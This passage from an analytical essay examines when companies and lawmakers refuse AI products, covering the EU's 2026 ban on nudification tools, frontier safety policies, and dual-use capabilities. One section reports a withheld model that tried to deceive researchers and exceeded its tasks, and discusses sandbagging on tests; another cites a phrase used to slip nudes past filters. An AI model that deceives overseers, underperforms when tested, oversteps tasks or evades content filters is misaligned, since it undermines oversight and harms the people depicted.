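Refusing to release a product deprives people of its benefits, and this loss is easy to overlook because they never find out what they missed. In the earlier photo editor example, with 10 million edits a day, keeping the product off the market would cost its users about a million dollars a day. Withholding a medical tool could lead to deaths. A critic can answer that the users get these benefits while other people suffer the harm, and that a company can often drop one function and keep the rest. That answer works for undressing people in photographs, but not for finding software flaws, where the useful and harmful functions are the same.

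Developers also learn from releasing a product, because millions of customers will try things that laboratory tests miss. Anthropic, for example, refined Fable 5's biology filter after launch. But outsiders may be harmed in the process, and sometimes the answer is already known. Barabas describes a Harvard study, launched during the Covid-19 outbreak of 2020, of whether having a lawyer at a first hearing helped people get out of jail. Critics at the same university said that existing research had already shown the benefit of lawyers, and that the money should have gone towards providing them. Similarly, fake nudes are already known to hurt people, so a public trial is not needed to establish that. A small, reversible release can still be the best way to study a harm that is mild and poorly understood.

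Refusal can also push people towards something worse. The Idaho Office of the Attorney General lists drug availability and supply restrictions among the reasons lethal injection became difficult, and the state turned to the firing squad. If some of those restrictions came from companies that didn't want their drugs used in executions, their refusal changed the method and may not have saved anyone. People disagree about whether the firing squad is worse. The Attorney General's office says legislators considered it more reliable, while Worth Rises cites experts who call it cruel.

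The worry that refusing to build a tool will push users to a more dangerous one is most persuasive when the user is the person at risk. Needle exchanges work because people who inject drugs don't want to catch HIV. A lonely teenager might likewise be better off with a well-guarded companion chatbot than with an unguarded one. But a man who wants a fake nude of a colleague gains nothing from a safer tool, because she is the one at risk.

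Another argument for release is that refusal gives power to a few companies. A company that withholds a capability usually still has it, and can use it privately or sell it to chosen customers. Outsiders can't easily check whether the danger is real or an excuse for keeping a lead. This is a strong objection to secret withholding, though a company can partly meet it by publishing its reasons and letting independent testers in. It is a weaker argument for an ordinary release, because a company that offers a capability through its own service still controls who gets it. Publishing open weights spreads the power, but can't be undone. A company that abandons a concept instead of building it has no product to use privately or sell to chosen customers.

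The people a system targets usually have even less power, because they can't opt out of it. Barabas uses the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's term "secondhand refusal" for cases in which engineers decline the work in solidarity with those people. The engineers may misjudge what those people want, which is a good reason to ask them first.

### Where each position is stronger

Refusal works best when few organisations can build the product, or when a norm against it can hold. A norm is easier to enforce if violations are visible and the penalty is severe. Execution chambers are hard to build in secret, but some firms may accept losing American Institute of Architects (AIA) membership for designing one. A feature in a popular app is just as visible, and an app store can remove the app. But neither the public nor an app store can see what somebody does with a downloaded model on a private computer.

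The case for harm reduction is stronger when a technology is widespread and a less harmful version exists. Police facial recognition is a mixed case. Prospect reports that more than 20 American cities and states had banned or restricted it by 2023, though some later reversed course. Robert Williams, a Black man from Michigan, spent 30 hours in custody after a system wrongly matched him to blurry footage of a thief. Where the police already have such a system, greater accuracy and a rule requiring other evidence before an arrest could prevent similar wrongful arrests. These changes wouldn't satisfy critics who object that the surveillance falls mainly on poor people. A city that hasn't bought a system can also still refuse to buy one.

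Nudification tools are widespread too, but a company can't offer a safer version because the harm comes from what the tools do. Refusing to build one keeps the function out of an app that millions of people already use, even though it won't eliminate existing tools. The company can also reduce harm by quickly removing fake nudes from any service it runs and helping the people depicted in them.

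## The European ban on nudification tools, and other legal tests

When one company refuses to build a product, its rivals can still build it. Lawmakers can ban the product for every company, but they have to describe it precisely enough for a regulator to recognise it. The EU's AI Act does this in Article 5, a list of banned practices that lawmakers extended to nudification tools in 2026.

### Practices that no safeguard makes lawful

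Most of the Act's rules let a company sell a risky system once it has reduced the risk. For example, the maker of software that ranks job applicants must test it, document it and let a person oversee it before selling it. Article 5 bans certain other systems outright. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the Act treats these practices as an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights and EU values. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and cover systems that manipulate or exploit people.

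The list includes social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The Act bans it when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A city that ranked applicants for public housing by their parking fines would break this rule, and a more accurate score or a better appeals process wouldn't make the ranking legal. The Act doesn't ban lawful scoring that uses records from the same part of life, such as a bank refusing a loan to somebody who failed to repay two earlier ones.

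Article 5 also bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre can't use it to check whether staff sound cheerful, and a university can't use it to identify bored students. Tiredness doesn't count as an emotion, so a haulage company may install a camera that alerts drowsy drivers. Software that only detects smiles is also lawful, but an employer may not use it to infer that somebody is happy.

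The Act's preamble bases the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools on doubts about the science and on the power that employers and schools have over the people they monitor. Doubts about the science would justify a ban everywhere, but a shop may use emotion recognition on its customers if it follows the Act's other rules. The difference in power better explains why the ban covers only workplaces and schools, because employees usually can't walk out as customers can.

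### What the 2026 amendment bans

The European Union added two more bans in July 2026, and they began to apply on 2 December. The first covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second covers child sexual abuse material regardless of consent, but national law may allow police to produce such material for an investigation, or testers to produce it to check whether a system complies.

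Recital 12, a paragraph of the amendment's preamble, explains the terms. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. An image is "realistic" if the person in it looks real, even if the scene does not, so a believable nude of a real woman riding a dragon would count, but a cartoon of her would not. The ban does not cover brightening an existing nude photograph or changing its background, because neither edit exposes more of the body.

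A provider breaks the ban by offering a system in the EU in either of these situations:

- Making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, capabilities or features, nobody has to modify the system significantly to get it, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

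The intended-purpose test covers harm that is built into a tool, and the safeguards test covers harm that can be mitigated. The older bans on social scoring and emotion recognition have no equivalent of the safeguards test. Lawmakers needed the safeguards test here because an ordinary photo editor can make the same picture as a nudification site, and they didn't want to ban photo editors.

Safeguards are adequate under recital 12 if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. Possible measures range from cleaning the training data to handling complaints. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs test results, not just a filter. But the recital doesn't specify a catch rate, and the state of the art keeps improving, so a filter that is adequate in December 2026 might not be a year later.

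The provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or that somebody reports. If users find that the words "anatomy lesson" get a nude past the filter, the provider has to close the gap. A company that runs its own service can look for such tricks and block them. A developer can't do this for open weights, so recital 12 requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. This is fair to the developer, but it makes the duty weakest for the systems whose misuse is hardest to stop.

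### Consent, development and users

A system made for intimate images can still be lawful. Under Recital 12, its provider should distribute it in a way that allows "reliable collection and demonstration of consent" from the person depicted. The selfie-only app imagined earlier might meet this condition. Having the user tick a box to declare that everyone has agreed surely would not, because it provides no evidence from the person depicted.

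The ban therefore doesn't outlaw nude images as such, and it lets providers develop models that can make them. A laboratory can train a model that draws realistic bodies and test its filters for a year before it has to satisfy the safeguards test.

The Act has a separate rule for deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making prohibited material. Such use is banned even when the system itself is lawful and the deployer has tricked its filters. The ban doesn't cover somebody who restores a wedding portrait with an image editor that has weak safeguards, or who generates a nude by accident.

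Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. That is probably too broad, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity, and the 2026 amendment didn't change the definition. An advertising agency that used an app to undress an actress would be a deployer, but a teenager who did the same to a classmate to amuse his friends probably wouldn't be. Whether the teenager had committed a crime would depend on national law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making such images and then publishing them.

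### How large the fines are

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A technology company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that for small and medium-sized enterprises the limit is whichever is lower. The operator of a nudification site that took in €2 million a year could therefore be fined at most €140,000, less than four weeks' income.

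Lawmakers set lower maximum fines for small companies to avoid ruining start-ups, but this also protects small companies whose whole business is illegal. An order to take the system off the market threatens those companies more than a fine does, if an authority can enforce it.

### A nudification site, a general model and a bikini tool

A dedicated nudification site fails the intended-purpose test because its menus and advertising offer to undress people. If the operator renamed it an "AI art studio" and wrote harmless instructions, its features would still make fake nudes a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, so the site would have to pass the safeguards test. It could pass only by blocking the pictures its customers want or by getting real consent from the people in them.

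A general image model with strong filters should pass. It wasn't designed to make fake nudes, so its legality depends on whether its safeguards are adequate. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) gives OpenAI and Google as examples of companies that block requests to show a person naked, and says that users can get around these blocks. One successful workaround doesn't automatically make the model illegal, because recital 12 accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such pictures. A workaround that anyone can repeat and that the company has known about for months would be much harder to defend.

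The third product edits photographs of strangers to show them in bikinis. For example, a user can upload a photograph of a woman at her desk at work and get back a picture of her sitting there in swimwear. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, includes such pictures among the ways these tools sexualise people, and mentions the chatbot Grok as a recent example. But recital 12 excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. The tool may therefore fall outside the ban, even though its intended use harms people who never agreed to it.

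Whether the ban covers a picture could depend on small details of the swimwear. The list of intimate parts includes "exposed buttocks", so a thong might bring a picture within the ban when an ordinary bikini would not. See-through fabric presumably would too. If the tool regularly produced such pictures, its maker would need adequate safeguards against them but could keep selling the tool for other pictures.

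Drawing the line at nudity keeps the ban from covering lawful tools that make similar edits. A clothes shop's virtual fitting room can put a customer in a bikini, and recital 12 expressly mentions try-on applications among the lawful ones. Another tool can make an identical edit to a photograph of a woman who hasn't agreed to it, and her lack of consent is the only important difference. If lawmakers had banned all realistic sexualised pictures made without consent, whether or not they show intimate parts, they would have had to define when a picture of a clothed person is sexualised, and every fitting room would have had to check whose photograph it had received. A woman edited into a bikini without her consent can still use national laws on privacy, dignity and the right to one's own image, which the amendment leaves in place.

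### What governments said during the drafting

Spain proposed the new ban while the EU was revising the AI Act mainly to simplify it and postpone some deadlines. Governments' comments up to late February 2026, collected in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), show support for the aim and some unease about the method. Belgium wanted protection that works before any harm occurs, but did not want it to delay the other changes. Ireland was in favour and asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia supported Spain's efforts and warned against duplicating existing EU laws.

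Finland opposed adding new bans at that stage, though it did not object to their aim. It argued that they would complicate the negotiations and delay the final text until closer to August 2026, when companies expected some of the Act's main duties to begin. The European Parliament approved the whole package in June by 423 votes to 57.

### Objections to the ban

The safeguards test is vague. A provider has to judge what is "reasonable", "adequate" and "sufficiently" reduced, and may learn the answer only when a regulator disagrees. On the day the ban began to apply, the European Commission was still collecting comments on its draft guidelines, and it will accept them until 8 January 2027. Its guidelines on the older bans came out two days after those bans took effect. Guidelines can't settle the matter anyway, since the Commission describes the earlier set as non-binding and leaves authoritative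 interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

A fixed catch rate would be clearer, but it would soon be outdated, and companies could tune their filters to the official test. The vagueness is also a problem mainly for makers of general tools, since the ban clearly applies to a site that advertises nudification.

Developers of open models worry about being held liable for how other people use their models. Köver reports AlgorithmWatch's warning that holding them liable for every conceivable misuse would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. The new rules partly address this concern by making anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, responsible for the result as a new system.

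The ban also restricts expression, as its drafters acknowledged. They argue in recital 14 that it is closely tailored. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people made without their consent, and only edits that increase nudity or explicitness. A tool for drawing cruel caricatures of politicians stays legal because the drawings aren't realistic, but a photorealistic nude of a prime minister is banned even as satire. The Act's rules on labelling AI-made content make allowances for satirical works, but the ban on intimate material does not. This limits satirists, though they can make nearly any political point without realistic intimate images.

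Some critics say the EU should have enforced the laws it already had. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority barred the nudification site Clothoff from processing Italian users' personal data, as MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025) reports. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor quoted in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, says EU law already allows authorities to order a platform to change or switch off a feature like Grok's. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) treats the investigations of X, the social network where Grok's pictures spread, as a test of those older laws.

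Supporters of the ban reply that the older laws dealt with such tools only indirectly. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the amendment through the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people saw "a lacuna in the law". Italy's order shows the gap, since it applied only to one site and one country's users. A ban on the product lets an authority act before anyone has found a fake picture of herself. But the critics mainly complained about enforcement, which a new law doesn't provide by itself.

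### The first day of the ban

Nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Their main response to the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the one site that had gone offline was governed by Estonian law.

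Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a woman who doesn't exist, to avoid undressing a real person. No site rejected the picture for its content. Eight began generating a nude image without payment, and six showed one for free.

The test can't quite prove that the sites broke the law, because the law protects only identifiable people and the face was artificial. In theory a site could have recognised this, though nothing suggests that any of them checked. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legal way to test them with real pictures that people donate. The donors' consent would make the resulting images lawful, and regulators could see whether a site asked for evidence of consent.

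No authority could have been expected to investigate and close ten sites in a morning, but the operators had known the date since July, and some countries weren't ready to enforce the ban at all. Die Grünen's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Green members of the European Parliament, criticized Austria for not yet having named a responsible authority. Ireland's AI Office was five months old. Germany had given the job to its Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its work under the Act.

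National authorities will have to deal with most of these sites. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems embedded in the largest online platforms. It would therefore supervise a chatbot like Grok, but not a small site that runs on somebody else's model. At least two of the ten sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

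Regulators can also pressure the companies that help these sites find customers. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the Commission wrote to Apple, Google and Meta on the ban's first day to ask what their app stores, search engine and social networks do to stop nudification apps from spreading. It used the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, because the AI Act's ban is aimed at those who provide and use the systems. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google to operate, and that the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta. An operator may find it easier to ignore a fine from another country than to do without web hosting and advertising.

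Closing the sites would still leave the models that power them. In July 2026, The Next Web reported on an audit by the research group AI Forensics of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and run small apps built on them. The audit found that only 3% of the apps it covered moderated their own output, and at least one that could produce nudified images had never been advertised for adult use. An unfiltered app like that could fail the safeguards test whatever its maker intended. But authorities would have to examine many small apps, and anyone can repost a copy of a deleted one.

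### Britain and the United States

The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* brings nudification tools under criminal law. In October 2026 the Home Office issued guidance for police on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The offences cover making a tool as well as supplying it, whereas the EU does not prohibit development. A criminal conviction may frighten the owner of a small company more than a fine of 7% of turnover, but police have to identify the owner first, and many operators are abroad.

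The main federal law in the United States, the Take It Down Act, covers the images but doesn't ban the tools that make them. Signed in May 2025, it makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including realistic fakes, without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. A nudification site that sends each picture privately to one customer probably isn't a platform of the kind the removal rule covers, although the customer commits a crime by posting the result. Victims might also sue the tool's maker, but American product liability law developed around physical injury.

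A removal deadline helps only after somebody has found the picture. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were depicted in or associated with fake pornography. "Associated" is a broad category that includes leftover search results for pictures that may never have existed. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait.

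Removal rules work poorly against those 22 pages, because there may be no fake image to remove until a visitor makes one. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban to cover such gateway pages, and want payment companies, web hosts and app stores to check whom they serve. They also note that Britain and the United States now require pictures to be removed within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. A woman in the EU can complain to a regulator about the tool used to make a fake nude of her, but has no guarantee that the picture will be removed within two days.

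## Developers' written conditions for not releasing a model or feature

AI companies also set their own conditions for release, which can apply earlier than a government ban, while a model is still in the laboratory. The best known are frontier safety policies, in which a developer lists abilities that would make its most advanced models dangerous and states what it will do when a model has them. The research group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a policy.

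Some companies have also ruled out whole kinds of product, such as weapons or emotion-recognition software, because of their purpose. Under frontier safety policies, release decisions depend instead on what a model can do.

### Four policies with a common structure

Of the four leading policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has gone longest without a new version. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but still rated a new model against it in November. The other three companies rewrote their policies in 2026. The latest versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are from April, and the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is from July.

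Each company describes a dangerous level of capability, tests its models for it, and releases a model that reaches that level only after adding safeguards it considers good enough, though Anthropic now follows this sequence more loosely than the others.

| Company | What triggers action | What permits release | Does any level mean stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. "Critical": it creates a new kind of threat. | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
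| Anthropic | Abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or automating research | The company's own judgement, explained in published Risk Reports | Only if Anthropic leads the field and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards | A written safety case that an internal body accepts | Not automatically |
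| Meta | The model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic attack | Measures that reduce the risk | The 2025 version required it if the risk could not be reduced, but Meta has since changed the wording |

Under OpenAI's rule for biology, a model reaches the High level if it could meaningfully help a "novice" (anyone with a basic technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI can keep developing such a model under tighter security, but it has to add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. It can argue that users won't be able to get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch those who do, or that the people given access won't misuse it.

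According to the framework's change log, "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Kletz, the engineer who preferred avoiding hazards to guarding against them, would have first asked whether the model needed the capability.

OpenAI gives no figure for "sufficiently". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Nobody can calculate the chance of a biological attack precisely enough to set a figure, but a company can measure how often its filters fail, and publishing a target for that rate would let outsiders see when the company missed it.

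The people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough work for the company that would earn money from the release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have the main role, and the company's policy provides for outside review of some Risk Reports. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's April version, calls the new governance section thin and finds that it relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

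These policies also cover only very large harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a fake nude falls far below the threshold. The company stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in 2025 because persuasion risks did not fit the criteria.

### Never, or not yet

OpenAI has the clearest rule for stopping development. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must then reduce the risk during development as well as after release. But OpenAI writes the standard and decides whether it has met that standard, so it can resume development without anyone else's agreement.

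GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level. OpenAI determined on 7 August that the model might be Critical for cyberattacks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That summer the company also paused some training for two weeks, partly because of a security incident. It released the model with stronger protections on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), so the framework's strictest rule delayed the release by about four weeks.

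According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally made a broader promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

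Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, saying the new version would keep what had worked and make the company more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, and it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its main argument against a pause by one company was that less careful developers would carry on, which could leave the world less safe. This is a version of the argument that someone worse will release the product anyway, applied to a whole research programme.

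Meta made a smaller change that could matter as much. It wrote in its *Frontier AI Framework* that if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk could not be mitigated, "we will stop development" and take the measures in a table. The matching sentence in the 2026 version keeps the measures but omits the promise to stop. A developer could restore that duty in the table, but readers would no longer find it in the main rule.

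Google DeepMind has been more tentative from early on. It wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its response to a dangerous model might include pausing deployment or development until adequate safeguards were available.

All of these rules, including the abandoned ones, make the decision not to release depend on conditions. This is sensible for many capabilities. A model that is capable in virology can help vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, and a filter that fails this year may work next year. A company that promised never to release such a model would give up its help with vaccines because the filters don't work now.

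A release condition that nobody can meet amounts to a permanent refusal. Suppose a company wrote that it would release a nudification tool only once the tool could no longer make fake nudes of people without their consent. No filter could satisfy that rule and leave the tool with most of its customers, so the company would never release it. But the refusal lasts only as long as the company keeps the condition fixed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta can all rewrite their conditions, and the last three did so within four months of one another.

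The law now limits this freedom a little. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can still change it if they publish the new version with their reasons. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to match the California law and the EU's code of practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its practices, some of which go beyond what the law requires and may be harder for a regulator to enforce.

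### What happens if a rival goes first

OpenAI may relax its safeguards in one of the framework's tracked areas if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also meet three conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

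The last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards to just above that company's level. Suppose OpenAI's filter catches 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's catches 90%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 91% and still be more protective than the rival, while letting through nine times as many dangerous requests as before. The first condition might rule this out, depending on whether OpenAI itself judged that people who wanted the dangerous help could already get it from the rival.

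The public acknowledgement may be a stronger restraint. A company that has to announce weaker safeguards and explain why gives customers and regulators a chance to object, but it also gives the rival's other competitors an excuse to weaken theirs.

Even without this clause, rival releases can affect OpenAI's decisions, because its advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, among other factors, when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. Rival releases don't change the capability threshold for biology, because its baseline is fixed at the tools available in 2021.

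By contrast, Anthropic promised in the February rewrite to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it had a clear lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company that is far ahead can delay without being overtaken. But if two companies with the same clause are level, neither has to delay, even if both think the risk is significant.

Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that some protections do little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. This argument is more convincing for securing model weights than for filters on Google's service. Google's security protects the public less if thieves can copy the weights of a rival's equally dangerous model, but a filter still stops Google's users from misusing its model.

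Under Meta's earlier policy, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model could fall below that level if another company had a similar one. The 2026 version instead covers models that would "substantially contribute", which more than one model can do. Meta therefore widened the range of models that can trigger action, although it weakened the wording on stopping.

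### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, and such behaviour is more dangerous when fewer people are watching.

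The Preparedness Framework covers this kind of problem. For a model with High or Critical capabilities, OpenAI has to consider safeguards against the model itself as well as against malicious users. One claim it can make in support of a release is that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming", though it would have struggled to make that claim for GPT-6.1 Astra.

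OpenAI continued to release other models. Its *Safety* news page lists documentation for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception", which apparently means dishonesty when something keeps the model from finishing a task.

The new model was at least as capable of harm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and AI self-improvement. The company had therefore withheld one model because of its behaviour, then released another with very dangerous abilities because it considered that model's behaviour and safeguards acceptable. The September decision delayed the product line rather than ending it, although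 GPT-6.1 Astra itself did not return.

A model that misbehaves is a different problem from a capability that people misuse. A model that lies about its work has a defect that harms the customer, among others, so nobody loses anything when the developer trains it not to lie. But when someone asks a photo editor for a fake nude, a model that makes one is doing what the customer wants, and the developer can prevent this only by denying the customer's request.

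Giving a model only to vetted users can reduce misuse by keeping some criminals out, but it helps much less with deception, since a deceptive model may lie to vetted users as readily as to anyone else. Deception is also harder to test for. A model that helps with fake nudes will usually do so in a test, but one that deceives people might behave well because it recognises the test. OpenAI lists this behaviour, which it calls "sandbagging", among its research concerns.

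OpenAI has since proposed moving the decision earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This partly answers Korzekwa's objection that an advanced system could do damage before anyone decides whether to sell it. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

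None of this would help decide whether a nudification tool should exist, because such a tool could follow every instruction, never deceive its developer and stay within its assigned task.

### Microsoft and emotion inference

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire functions in its Azure Face service that claimed to infer a person's emotional state, along with those that estimated traits such as age and gender. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using them.

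Microsoft's reasons included privacy concerns, the lack of expert agreement on what an emotion is, and the possibility that a link between expression and feeling may not hold across regions and groups of people. Like Sharma's criticism of "Impossible AI", these are objections to the function itself, not to its error rate.

Microsoft still planned to use the capability in controlled settings to help people with disabilities, for example in Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind users. A blind person benefits from hearing that a friend is smiling, but the scientific doubts still apply if the app reports that the friend is happy. Withdrawing a general tool that an employer could have used on its staff was easier to justify than implying that the same inference becomes reliable when the user has a good reason for it.

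The withdrawal was probably easier to maintain because it was narrow. Customers could still use the service to detect faces, and Microsoft gave up little of what it sold. The EU's later ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools also made the function less attractive to sell in Europe. But many general AI models will now describe the expression in an uploaded photograph, so a company that retires a dedicated function has less influence over whether people can get it.

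### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google made a much broader commitment in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Its new AI principles included four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies mainly intended to injure people
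- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

The items on weapons and human rights excluded applications because of their purpose. Better safeguards would not lift the exclusion on weapons, because a weapon that works properly still injures people. The first item was more flexible, because Google could proceed despite a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risk and added suitable safety constraints. The company also said it would continue to work with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

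Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after publishing it, and replaced it with principles about weighing benefits against foreseeable risks, human oversight and respect for international law. Its leaders wrote of a global competition for AI and argued that democracies should lead it. The company no longer had a public rule against building weapons, though its leaders did not announce a decision to build them.

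Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page gives the same date for the second version of its capability framework, so the company dropped a list of unacceptable purposes and updated its list of dangerous abilities on the same day. Both lists can be useful, but the list of abilities can't replace the list of purposes, because a targeting system might use no ability near a critical threshold and still be a weapon.

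There is a reasonable case for the change, because a democratic country may need defensive weapons, and a company that refuses to help build them leaves the work to others. Someone who accepts that case could still want Google to name the weapons it would refuse to make, as many governments do by treaty. The new principles don't name any, so employees and customers have to find out from each contract what Google is willing to make.

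### Adult content in ChatGPT

By contrast, OpenAI has kept its restriction on erotica longer than it planned. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but the company postponed the change more than once. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the project had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied.

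OpenAI made the release of erotic writing for adults depend on checking users' ages and keeping minors out, a condition that better technology could meet. A story about invented characters exposes no real person, so it mostly avoids the harm to outsiders that makes a nudification tool unacceptable. If children are the main concern, reliable age checks could mitigate the harm.

The age check would still have to be very accurate, because one that classed 5% of minors as adults would let in 50,000 of every million minors who tried. OpenAI could ask everyone for an identity document instead, but some adults would refuse to link their names to their erotic conversations. Neither method would protect an adult who became too attached to the chatbot, so the company might need other safeguards for its intended customers.

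OpenAI's restriction on erotica has probably lasted partly because it is the default, and OpenAI has to build an age check it trusts before it can lift it. Google, by contrast, could end its commitment on weapons by editing a web page.

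## Dual-use capabilities: withholding, restricting or removing them

A company can rule out weapons or erotica because each has a recognisable purpose. A dual-use capability is harder to rule out because the useful output and the harmful one can be identical. Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a popular program that lets anyone take control of it by sending a file name longer than 255 characters. The program's maintainers need a description of the flaw to fix it, but a criminal can use the same description to break into any computer that still runs the old version.

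An AI tool that finds software flaws resembles a nudification tool in one respect, because a filter that blocked every report of a flaw would leave nothing worth using. But the public would lose far more if those reports were blocked. Banks, hospitals and power stations run on software with undiscovered flaws, and they are safer if someone who wants to fix those flaws finds them before an attacker does. The developer should therefore not necessarily withhold the capability just because no filter can separate its harms from its benefits.

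### What the decision depends on

Most cases turn on five questions:

- How bad is the worst harm that misuse could plausibly cause?
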